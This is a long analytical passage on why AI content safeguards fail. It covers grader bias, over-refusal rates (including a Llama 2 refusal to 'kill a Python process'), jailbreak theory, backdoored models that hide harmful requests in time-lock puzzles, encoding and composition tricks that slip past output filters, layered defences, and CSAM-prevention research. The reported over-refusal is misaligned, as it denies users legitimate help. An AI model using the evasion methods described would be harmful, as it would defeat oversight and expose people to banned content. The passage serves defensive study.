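With a true attack success rate (here the share of attempts that succeed) of 30%, the measured rate for the same outputs ranges from 2% to 40%, depending on the grader. Phi-3.5-mini comes closest to the true rate, but only by luck, because its false alarms offset most of the violations it misses. Larger graders would probably do better, and Gao did not test any of the leading commercial models.

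The last column is closer to the hypothetical editing service, which lets through one forbidden request in a thousand. Every grader overestimates the failure rate here because it wrongly flags some of the 999 harmless outputs. A provider that published the classifier's figure would report a failure rate 160 times too high.

Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct, as do Schwinn and colleagues. For the HarmBench classifier, precision was 83.5%. The correction works acceptably in the first test, where it turns 404 into 337, but the result is not useful in the second, where it turns 160 into 134. Precision depends on how common violations are, and they made up 45% of Gao's sample.

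A better correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the formula for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The correction recovers the right answer in both tests only if $q_0$ and $q_1$ are exactly right, which they never are. If the classifier's $q_0$ were off by one percentage point, the second test would give a corrected rate of 1.3% or an impossible −1.1%, when the true rate is 0.1%. Calibrating on 326 harmless outputs leaves a standard error of about two points in $q_0$. When failures are rare, someone therefore has to look at the flagged outputs.

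The correction also becomes less stable as the grader gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction's variance grows with $1/J^2$, where $J$ is the denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. For Anna's photograph, a grader that sees only the image has a $J$ of zero, so the formula divides by zero and cannot make up for the fact the grader is missing.

Human review of flagged outputs doesn't catch violations that the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for AI agents that handle transactions. The grader recognised roughly a fifth of the known defect patterns, and on one data set it reported no defects. The paper concludes that a near-zero defect rate from such a grader doesn't indicate the true rate.

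These studies all graded text. A comparable study for CSAM would need a labelled collection of material that is itself illegal to hold.

### The cost of blocking too much

Al Hasan and Biswas give an example of over-refusal by an older model, Llama 2. A user asked it how to "kill a Python process", meaning stop a running computer program, and the model declined to help harm any living being, "including a Python process".

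Most filters give each request a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more lawful ones. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared defences and found that a mechanism that reduced refusals also blocked fewer unsafe prompts.

Between different models, though, the trade-off almost disappears. On one set of prompts, Al Hasan and Biswas found these rates:

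| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models the correlation between the two errors was −0.032, so a model that refuses a lot is not thereby a safe one. Better training can reduce both errors at once, at least until the remaining mistakes concern facts that the model cannot see. (The prompts were fixed, so the last column would look worse against an adaptive attacker.)

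Refusal rates for commercial models depend heavily on the test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent several thousand prompts to production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an established collection of questions that only sound dangerous. On FalseReject, another collection, they refused 15.2% to 45.2%. On the hard part of OR-Bench, filters blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

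Each added safeguard can increase the number of harmless prompts that are refused. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. That number rose to 26 with a separate guard model and to 39 with a prompt that encouraged the model to refuse. On a harder sample of 400 prompts, the same refusal-encouraging prompt led to 86% refusals.

Many image generators also refuse harmless requests, according to *OVERT* (2025), which tested them with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones in nine categories.

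Ordinary users rarely write prompts like those in these collections. *PGuard* (2026) presents a family of filters and reports that they blocked between 0.11% and 0.60% of harmless requests in real traffic that mixed text with other media. The invented editing service receives 9,990,000 ordinary requests a day, so a filter with those error rates would block between about 11,000 and 60,000 lawful edits a day to stop fewer than 10,000 forbidden ones.

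### A forbidden category with a perfect definition

Kim and colleagues designed a 2024 experiment to test whether a perfect definition would solve the problem. The forbidden content was the word "purple". They divide a defence into two steps. The developer first writes or trains a working definition $\hat{F}$ of the forbidden set $F$, and then builds something to enforce it. An error of definition is an output that belongs to $F$ but not to $\hat{F}$, or the reverse. An error of enforcement is an output that $\hat{F}$ covers and the system produces anyway. Most safety tests mix the two kinds of error. With "purple", $F$ and $\hat{F}$ are identical, so every failure is an error of enforcement.

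ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions on 17 topics likely to elicit the word, and 285 of them were kept for testing. Three models with about 7 billion parameters avoided the word in only 11% to 15% of their answers. After training on pairs of good and bad answers, all three avoided it in every answer.

The team then attacked the trained models, using full access to their weights. Under attack, the models avoided the word in at most 3.5% of their answers. Retraining them on examples of the attacks fixed this only temporarily.

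Screening requests worked little better. The team tried rewording each request before the model saw it, showing the model examples of refusals, and rejecting statistically unusual text. All three measures worked perfectly on ordinary questions, but when attackers knew which one was in use, they worked on between 0% and 37.5% of prompts, depending on the model and the measure.

At least for small models like these, the experiment rules out the comfortable idea that jailbreaks succeed only because "harmful" is a vague word.

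Kim and colleagues also applied output checking, the one measure that had stopped the word, to an existing benchmark for toxic language. They used the benchmark's own scoring tool as a filter. Measured toxicity, which had ranged from 32% to 92% across the five models, fell to zero for all of them, with no loss on a reading-comprehension test. But because the filter and the grader were the same program, the score was certain to be zero even if the tool identified toxicity badly. If a regulator published its grader, providers could use it as a filter and get the same result.

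An output filter is only as good as its definition of forbidden content, and for most such content that definition has to be a trained classifier rather than a word search. The HarmBench classifier caught 263 of Gao's 270 violations, but when Kim and colleagues used it as the filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers on a reading-comprehension test.

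## Is perfect prevention mathematically impossible?

Perfect prevention is possible, because a system that refuses every request never produces banned output. Several papers nonetheless claim to prove it impossible. A correct proof needs a premise that excludes such a system, and finding that premise is a quick way to see what the theorem is about. The four main papers below were published between 2023 and 2025, and three of them have such a premise. The fourth, which argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, does not, and its main conclusion doesn't follow from its proof.

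### Rare behaviour that a prompt can make likely

A plain language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so it breaks the absolute guarantee before any attacker arrives. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that an attacker can also make the probability of bad behaviour large. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

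$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ is a component that behaves badly, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is one that behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the model receives a prompt. The intuition is that the model learned to imitate all the many sources in its training data, including some nasty ones.

A prompt changes the weights. If the bad component is much more likely than the good one to produce the text $s$, then seeing $s$ is evidence that the bad component is the one writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds in its favour become

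$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

The theorem assumes that each further sentence typical of the bad component raises the logarithm of the second fraction by more than $\beta$ on average. A prompt of the following length, in sentences, is then enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The term $\epsilon$ is the gap that may remain between the model's average behaviour and the bad component's. Because $\alpha$ appears only inside a logarithm, making the behaviour rarer helps little. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After four sentences the bad component has about a third of the weight, and after five it has more than 98%. If training made the behaviour another billion times rarer, nine sentences would still give the bad component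 most of the weight. These values are plausible. For two behaviours in the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 5 to 20 and $\alpha$ at between roughly one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion.

Some common safeguards make the attacker write a longer prompt but don't remove the problem. If the provider puts its own instructions before the user's text, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the text and counts in favour of the good component. A provider can also generate $n$ answers and return the best-behaved one, which adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the prompt the attacker needs. With $\beta = 5$, choosing among 1,000 answers adds less than a sentence and a half.

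Wolf and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model, using a stand-in for the bad component. The model began to behave badly after about three sentences of prompting, close to the predicted length, and a preset instruction delayed this by about one sentence. $\beta$ was about five times larger in this model than in the version without training on human feedback. They therefore conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

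Describing a model as a mixture of a good and a bad component assumes almost nothing, because anyone can split any distribution into a better and a worse part. The theorem needs two stronger assumptions, that the bad component stays bad whatever prompt it receives and that it remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. Nobody can separate a real model into these components to check either assumption. The conclusion also concerns only the average quality of the model's next sentence, so it doesn't show that a user can get a complete and usable forbidden output.

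The theorem assumes $\alpha > 0$, so it does not apply to a system that refuses everything. If a model cannot behave badly at all, $\alpha$ is zero and the prompt required to make it misbehave becomes infinitely long. The theorem also concerns only the model, so it does not rule out an absolute guarantee for a whole system that includes an exact output filter. This fits the experiment with the word "purple", in which attackers defeated every trained model but not a program that discarded any output containing the word.

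### Judging a text by what it does

That program worked because the rule concerned the form of the text. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, contrast such rules with rules about meaning, such as a ban on programs that damage a computer. They connect the problem of enforcing such a ban to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. A question that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case is called undecidable.

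Suppose a perfect filter could tell whether any given program will delete the user's files. For any program $Q$ that deletes nothing, we could write a new program that runs $Q$ and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files only if $Q$ stops, so the filter could determine whether any such $Q$ stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every $Q$, so the perfect filter can't exist. Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues use, extends this result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

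*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* turns the argument into an exact condition. If a model can output any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide what is forbidden. Where no such algorithm exists, a provider can still block everything forbidden, but only by also blocking infinitely many permitted outputs. The system that refuses everything is an extreme case of this, so the theorem doesn't contradict it. Another of the paper's theorems matters to inspectors. If there are infinitely many forbidden outputs, no general procedure can tell from a filter's code whether the filter blocks them all. (An inspector might still manage to prove it for one simple filter.)

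All of this assumes unlimited length and memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real computers have neither and that Rice's theorem therefore "does not technically apply" to them. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, the number of possible pictures has about 7.6 million digits but is finite, so a fixed list of forbidden pictures could exist in principle. Nobody could write that list, and no list would settle the question of consent for Anna's photograph. Neither obstacle comes from undecidability, which is close to irrelevant for the images that the EU and Minnesota ban. Undecidability matters more for computer code, where recognising malicious programs is also difficult in practice.

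Glukhov and colleagues use different assumptions to obtain a limit that also holds for short outputs. They assume that the model can rewrite its output by any reversible rule the user describes, and that a rewritten forbidden text is still forbidden if the user can reverse the rule. The filter examines only the output and has no information about which rules the user can reverse. For any permitted text, some rule would turn a forbidden text into it, so a safe filter has to treat every permitted text as a possible disguise. The filter can therefore be consistent only if it forbids everything or permits everything.

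The proof is valid, but it defines forbidden content very broadly. A holiday snapshot would count as forbidden because some code might exist in which it stands for something else, and a court is unlikely to read a ban that way. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that a filter that examines only outputs can miss content the model has disguised. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result doesn't cover filters that examine the request and the output together. They also note that models in 2023 often made mistakes when following complicated instructions, which gave some accidental protection. That protection has presumably shrunk as models have improved.

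### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues' other argument applies even to rules about form. A harmful program consists of functions that harmless programs also use, and a user can request each one in a separate conversation. A filter that checks each output on its own would have no grounds for blocking any of them.

The danger is limited because the user must know how to put the parts together. Someone could assemble any text from single letters, for example, but only if they already knew the text. The problem is serious only where assembling the parts is much easier than making them, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this has to be judged case by case.

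In the worst case, a system with two permitted outputs can leak anything. A choice between "yes" and "no" carries one bit of information, and any file is a string of bits. If the model behind the filter encoded a one-megabyte picture in its answers, a user could in theory obtain it in 8 million requests, or about 93 days at one request per second. Only a system with a single permitted output rules out such leaks completely, though an ordinary limit on requests would make them very slow.

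Composition doesn't break the absolute guarantee as defined earlier, because the user assembles the forbidden content outside the system and no single output $S(x)$ is in the forbidden set $F$. A provider could therefore meet the guarantee and still fail to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. To close this gap, $F$ would have to include sequences of outputs, and the provider would have to recognise the same person across conversations and accounts.

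### A filter weaker than the model

Providers often place a small, fast filter in front of a large, slow model, because checking every request with a second large model is expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that such a filter can't protect every possible model. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, the solution comes from the number

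$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. If $t$ is chosen well, the model has enough time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't.

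Ball and colleagues then describe a model that behaves normally on almost all ordinary prompts, but when certain prompts contain a hidden puzzle, it solves the puzzle and carries out the harmful request locked inside. To the filter, these prompts look like the natural variation in what people write. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter much faster than the model can detect these prompts at most slightly better than by guessing. The theorem also requires the filter to let ordinary prompts through, which rules out blocking everything.

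One could object that nobody would build such a model, and Ball and colleagues admit that it may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses that look artificial on paper have often turned out to be real, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform in which someone stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. They conclude that filtering harmful inputs without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which proves that some models defeat every fast filter but doesn't show that any model on the market does. The result is more worrying for a company that builds its service on someone else's model, because testing that model with ordinary prompts would almost never reveal the hidden behaviour.

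A stronger filter gets around the puzzle, but the paper's other theorems still apply to it. If the attacker shares a secret key with the model, or knows a public key built into it, then under standard cryptographic assumptions no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can recognise the harmful prompts, even if it has more computing power than the model. Letting the filter rewrite prompts, not just reject them, doesn't solve the problem in general either.

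Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output filters that have more computing power than the model, when an output's harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Most of what makes an intimate image forbidden is visible in the image, though consent is a major exception, so this theorem applies more to complex advice than to images.

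### The argument from incompleteness

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims the most general result of the four. He concludes that for any policy, some prompts evade it and jailbreak the system, whatever the system's design. He derives this from a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

Let $\Gamma$ be the set of prompts that the policy blocks, which Vassilev shows to be infinite if prompts can have any length. For a prompt $x$ in $\Gamma$ and a large number $n$, consider this statement:

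> Every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits.

There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for at least one blocked prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a prompt with a valid proof, and outputs that prompt. The program needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest. For large $n$, it would therefore be much shorter than $n$ bits, yet output a prompt that no program of $n$ bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the statement for any blocked prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many.

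The argument is sound up to this point, but it doesn't prove that jailbreaks exist. Every step also holds for a system that refuses everything, which no prompt can jailbreak. For that system, $\Gamma$ contains all prompts and is infinite, and there are still true statements about program lengths that no checker can verify.

The unprovable statement concerns how compactly a program can describe a prompt. Deciding whether to block the prompt doesn't require that information, and the proof covers only prompts that the policy already blocks. The same problem appears with a less extreme policy, such as blocking every prompt that contains the word "purple". The theorem holds for these infinitely many prompts, but a simple word search catches every one.

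Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. It uses the same statement about program lengths, so it has the same gap. It also has a separate problem in one of the proof's two cases, where the statement is false for every blocked prompt. There is then no unprovable truth, but Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied anyway.

This does not show that robust safeguards exist. Vassilev observes that ambiguous language gives attackers practically limitless ways to hide their intent, and that no organisation could test every prompt that fits into a modern system. He sensibly recommends that providers keep searching for new jailbreaks and update their policies. But these points rest on experience with attacks and on the number of possible prompts, so they would be just as convincing without Gödel.

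### What the escapes cost

The sound results leave several ways out. The table lists four kinds of system and asks whether each of the arguments still applies.

| System | Can a prompt make rare forbidden output likely? | Does undecidability rule out a perfect filter? | Can permitted parts add up to a forbidden whole? | Can a hidden puzzle defeat the prompt filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses from a fixed list of checked outputs | No | No | Yes, in the worst case | No, because the list contains nothing harmful |
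| Has no capability to produce the content | No | No | Yes, if it can still make the parts | No, because the model cannot obey the request |
| Accepts only short inputs and gives short outputs | Only if the limit leaves enough room | No | Yes | Only if the limit leaves enough room |
| Has a prompt filter as strong as the model | Yes, as far as the model itself is concerned | Yes | Yes | No, unless the model and the attacker share a key |

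**A fixed list** suits a bank's help line with 200 approved answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter version that also limits users to approved requests. If the outputs are deterministic, the provider can then replace the model with a lookup table. In principle, it could check every combination of entries in advance, although the number of combinations could make this impractical. Disguised content is unlikely to get through, because it would have to match an approved answer exactly. The hypothetical image-editing service, however, could offer only a catalogue of stock pictures, so customers could no longer edit their own photographs.

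**A missing capability** is attractive because a jailbreak can't make a model do something it is unable to do. An editor that had never learned what a realistic human body looks like couldn't generate a realistic intimate image, but it would also be bad at retouching beach photographs. (Removing only the unwanted capability from a trained model is a separate, practical problem.) Even an editor without the capability might not comply with a law that covers manipulation as well as generation, because if a user uploads an illegal picture and the editor only brightens it, the output is still illegal.

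To avoid the problem by limiting input length, a provider would have to keep inputs very short. In the example with $\beta = 5$, even a five-sentence limit would be too high, and many honest requests are longer than that. This approach can't work for an image editor, because the uploaded photograph is part of the input. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than 3 million numbers.

A filter as strong as the model could roughly double the computing needed for each request. Ball and colleagues also ask how the provider would make sure that the filter behaves well. If the provider could be sure of that, it might as well let the filter answer the requests instead of the untrusted model.

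Some bans can also be perfectly enforced on AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specific actions if it can observe each action and stop it before it happens. A company could block every email to an outside address without predicting what the agent will write. This works only for actions that a program can recognise. An image editor's only relevant action is to return an image, so a monitor would have to determine whether the image is banned, just as an output filter does.

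### An input that exists and an input that someone can find

Online banking works even though every account has a password that opens it, because the password is hard to find. The risk from jailbreaks likewise depends on how hard they are to find. Suppose exactly one of the $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens produced a forbidden output. An absolute guarantee would then be false, but this would make no practical difference, because an attacker who had guessed a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than $10^{27}$ of them.

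A bounded-attacker guarantee would still hold in this case, because no attacker within realistic bounds would find that prompt. An average-rate guarantee can hold despite infinitely many errors, because all of them could involve texts too long for any user to request. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* stresses that its theorem concerns the number of outputs and sets no minimum for the average error.

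Wolf and colleagues come closest to showing that failing inputs are easy to find. They prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad component succeed. With the values they measured for one behaviour, their formula gives a six-sentence prompt a 90% chance of success. Attackers don't have access to the bad component of a commercial model, but the experiment with the stand-in suggests that an approximation can be enough, at least for a small open-weight model.

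Ball and colleagues' proof is set up so that an attacker can make a harmful prompt about as quickly as an ordinary one, but it doesn't establish whether anyone has deployed a model that would obey that prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' constructions need a capable, cooperative model and, for composition, a user who knows how to assemble the parts. Vassilev acknowledges that his proofs don't give attackers a method.

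A system can also be easy to attack even when none of these theorems rules out protecting it. For instance, undecidability cannot explain why the models trained to avoid the word "purple" failed, because a perfect test for the word exists. None of the four main papers estimates how many requests, hours or dollars it would take to find a working prompt for a particular commercial system.

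## How do safeguards block forbidden content, and why do they miss some?

Suppose a user of the hypothetical image-editing service uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a realistic intimate version. The company has several chances to stop this. Before launch, it trained the model to decline such requests. An input classifier labels the request. If the request passes, the model generates a picture, which an output classifier labels before the user receives it. The company also decides who may hold an account, monitors activity and fixes the failures it learns about.

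Each of these layers has different information to work with:

| Layer | Information it uses | Information it lacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request, as the model interprets it | Who is asking, and how the finished picture will look | Training, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Input classifier | The text and the uploaded photograph | The output | Extra computing for all 10 million daily requests, and false alarms |
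| Output classifier | The finished picture, and sometimes the request | Consent, and the true age of the person shown | A delay, and the computing spent on pictures that nobody receives |
| Account checks | Identity, payment details and past behaviour | The user's intentions, and other accounts the same person holds | Privacy, and customers who leave |
| Monitoring | Patterns across many requests | What users do outside the service | Stored data and human reviewers |
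| Repair | Failures that someone has found | Failures that nobody has found | The images produced before the fix |

### Refusal training and rare outputs

Developers often teach refusals with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a separate reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the simplest version, an answer $s$ with the score $r(s)$ moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

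$$\big(r(s)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s)$$

where $p_\theta(s)$ is the probability that the model gives this answer and $b$ is a typical score. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points towards weights that would make the answer more likely, so a score below $b$ pushes the weights the other way.

The algorithm can make this correction only for answers that the model has written. As Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, training makes bad answers rarer, which leaves fewer of them to correct. If a forbidden answer has a probability of one in a million, a training run that draws 100,000 answers to the same request has about a 90% chance of never producing it. Its probability may still fall indirectly, when training suppresses similar answers. But at a failure rate of one in a million,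 the invented service would still produce its ten forbidden images a day.

Zhao and colleagues showed this effect in a very small language model, using one prompt and answers of at most two tokens so they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard training cut this probability quickly at first, then barely reduced it further. Their method trains a second model to find bad answers, so that the algorithm always has some to correct. With this method, the probability kept falling to a much lower level, while the average score barely changed. The method roughly doubles the computing needed per training step, and it reduces rare failures but does not eliminate them.

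### Classifiers before and after generation

*Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes input moderation, which judges the request, from output moderation, which judges the response. Either kind can examine one text alone or both together. Examining both texts helps when a response such as "yes, that would work" means nothing without the request.

According to Wu and colleagues, small classifiers are easy to get around, while large language models classify better but cost providers too much to run on every request. Their solution is a small classifier that reads signals the main model computes anyway. When the main model produces the first token of its answer, its internal state reflects the whole request, and by the last token it reflects the answer too. The classifier reads that state only at these two points, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the length of the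 text. It has at most 4.7 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for some of the alternatives.

A filter that reads the model's internals also falls outside the theorem about hidden puzzles, which concerns filters without such access. This doesn't make it unbeatable. Wu and colleagues tested theirs against nine jailbreaking methods, and an attacker is free to invent a tenth. (Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both requests and answers, are a later example that outsiders have attacked at length.)

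An output classifier can judge the picture itself, however innocently the user worded the request, but only after the company's computers have made it. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, suggests research into checks that work before the generator has finished.

Legal limits also make a good CSAM classifier hard to build. In the United States, AI developers generally may not hold CSAM or train on it, though the law may let them extract numerical summaries from material they detect on their own platforms. Developers can also obtain hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known files. Hashes help clean training data, but a newly generated image won't be on any list of known files. Because of the legal limits on testing, some developers report testing harmless stand-ins, while others report avoiding such tests altogether.

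### Where to set the threshold

The company has to choose the score above which its classifier blocks a request. Suppose the scores of ordinary requests form a bell curve, the scores of forbidden requests form another of the same width, and the centres are four standard deviations apart. If the threshold is $z$ standard deviations above the centre of the ordinary curve, then

$$\text{false alarms} = 1-\Phi(z), \qquad \text{misses} = \Phi(z-4)$$

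where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For the service's 10,000 forbidden and 9,990,000 ordinary requests a day, this gives:

| Forbidden requests missed | Missed per day | Lawful requests blocked | Blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.08% | 7,900 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.93% | 93,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.7% | 470,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 18% | 1.8 million |

To reduce the misses from 500 to ten a day with this classifier alone, the company would have to refuse almost a fifth of lawful requests. A better classifier would move the two curves apart and improve every row. Attackers push the curves back together by rewording forbidden requests until they score like ordinary ones.

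### Accounts, monitoring and repair

Classifiers usually check one exchange at a time, while account rules can limit how often someone tries to get forbidden content. Shah and colleagues write that a provider can offer a risky capability only to vetted users and restrict users who often trigger its monitors.

The second kind could help the invented service a lot. If the company closes an account after three blocked attempts, a user's chance of success falls from 9.5%, the earlier figure for 100 tries, to about 0.3%. The rule reduces $k$, the number of requests an attacker can send in the bounded-attacker guarantee. This works only if the company can stop the same person from opening more accounts, since another 33 would bring the total back to about 100 tries.

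False alarms make it hard to strictly apply a rule that closes accounts after three strikes. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.93% of lawful requests would give a photographer a third strike after about 320 lawful edits on average. The company would therefore need stronger evidence to close an account than to block a request.

Monitoring can detect a user who collects pieces of forbidden content that are each permitted on their own. Shah and colleagues mention three methods: classifiers that output a probability of harm, the model's internal signals, and manual audits. Manual audits for CSAM can harm the auditors, since Kale and colleagues warn that exposure can cause trauma.

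Monitoring often detects a jailbreak only after it has produced an image, so much of its value depends on how quickly the company then fixes the problem. In the earlier example, people using the jailbreak got about 1,000 images a day, so they would get about 3,000 if the fix took three days and about 90,000 if it took three months. The usual fix is to add the successful requests to a classifier's training examples, but this may stop only that version of the attack, as happened with the models trained to avoid the word "purple".

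### Three layers that each miss one in twenty

Suppose the company measures three of its layers separately and finds that each misses 5% of forbidden requests. Write $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ for the events that the first, second and third layer miss a given request. The chance that it gets through all three is

$$\Pr(M_1)\cdot\Pr(M_2\mid M_1)\cdot\Pr(M_3\mid M_1, M_2)$$

If the errors are independent, each factor is 0.05 and the product is 0.000125, so on average 1.25 of the 10,000 forbidden requests get through each day. If the same requests defeat all three layers, the second and third factors are 1, and 500 get through each day. Measuring each layer separately gives the same results in both cases, so the company can't tell which applies without testing the layers together.

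Combining independent classifiers would block far fewer lawful requests than relying on one stricter classifier. Three independent classifiers at the 5% setting would together block about 275,000 lawful requests a day. A single classifier of the same quality would have to block about 3.7 million to get down to the same 1.25 misses.

A small overlap in what the layers miss removes most of this benefit. Suppose 1% of forbidden requests get past every layer, each layer still misses 5% overall, and the layers' other errors are independent. About 101 requests a day would then get through, roughly 80 times as many as with full independence, and 100 of them would come from that 1%. Improving one layer on the other 99% would make almost no difference.

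The layers can make the same errors because they learned from the same examples, follow the same written definition or were built from the same base model. They may all misclassify a request unlike anything in those examples. For intimate images, some shared errors are unavoidable, because no layer that judges only the request and picture can distinguish Anna's request from her former partner's.

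Attackers increase the overlap because they don't pick requests at random. Even with independent errors, about one request in 8,000 gets past all three layers. If it succeeds because of its wording and not by luck, whoever finds it can send it again and publish it. An adaptive attacker can find one in fewer than 8,000 tries by using each reply to guide the next attempt. Soon many of the requests reaching the service are copies of the few that get past every layer, unlike the mix on which the company measured its 5% miss rate.

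A company can make its safeguards harder to evade by choosing layers that check different things, so that an attacker has to get past each one in a different way. Rewording a request may get it past an input classifier, but it doesn't change the visual features an output classifier checks for in an intimate picture, or what the account's history contains.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

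All of these layers try to control an ability the model has. A developer can also try to build a model without that ability by filtering its training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. For the final phase, a gentler version used a classifier to return harmless documents to the training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

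The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without multiple-choice options, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities. The team then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The models were substantially resistant to this training, whereas people had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

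This result is encouraging but limited. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, because an attacker who can run 100 can probably run thousands. Getting good training material may be a bigger obstacle. The research data they used, a fairly harmless stand-in, and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtered models could also still use information in the prompt, and they performed well when the team supplied a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by training the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. The two methods complemented each other against separate attacks, but no model resisted retraining combined with supplied passages, even with both safeguards.

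O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small part of that data, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Models that other researchers trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. Generating an intimate picture also requires no rare facts, only shapes and textures that also appear in many lawful photographs.

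### Combining things learned separately

An image generator can combine features that never appeared together in its training data. Kale and colleagues trained generators on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people with eyeglasses, but none of people with both. The generators could still produce blonde people wearing glasses if they had seen enough examples of each feature.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be a picture, $a$ the label "blonde" and $b$ the label "glasses". If the two labels are independent of each other once the picture is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

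$$p(x\mid a,b)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid a)\,p(x\mid b)}{p(x)}$$

A model can estimate each term on the right from pictures that carry only one of the labels. It also has to generalise, giving some probability to pictures it has never seen, but any generator that does more than copy its training set can do this. Customers rely on this ability whenever they ask for a scene nobody has photographed.

Removing every illegal picture from the training data is not enough to prevent a model from producing CSAM, because the model may combine what it learned from harmless pictures of children and from lawful adult material. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping the two apart in training data, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

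Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested one safeguard, removing pictures of children from training data. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of the pictures. On the billion-image collections that developers commonly use, it would miss millions.

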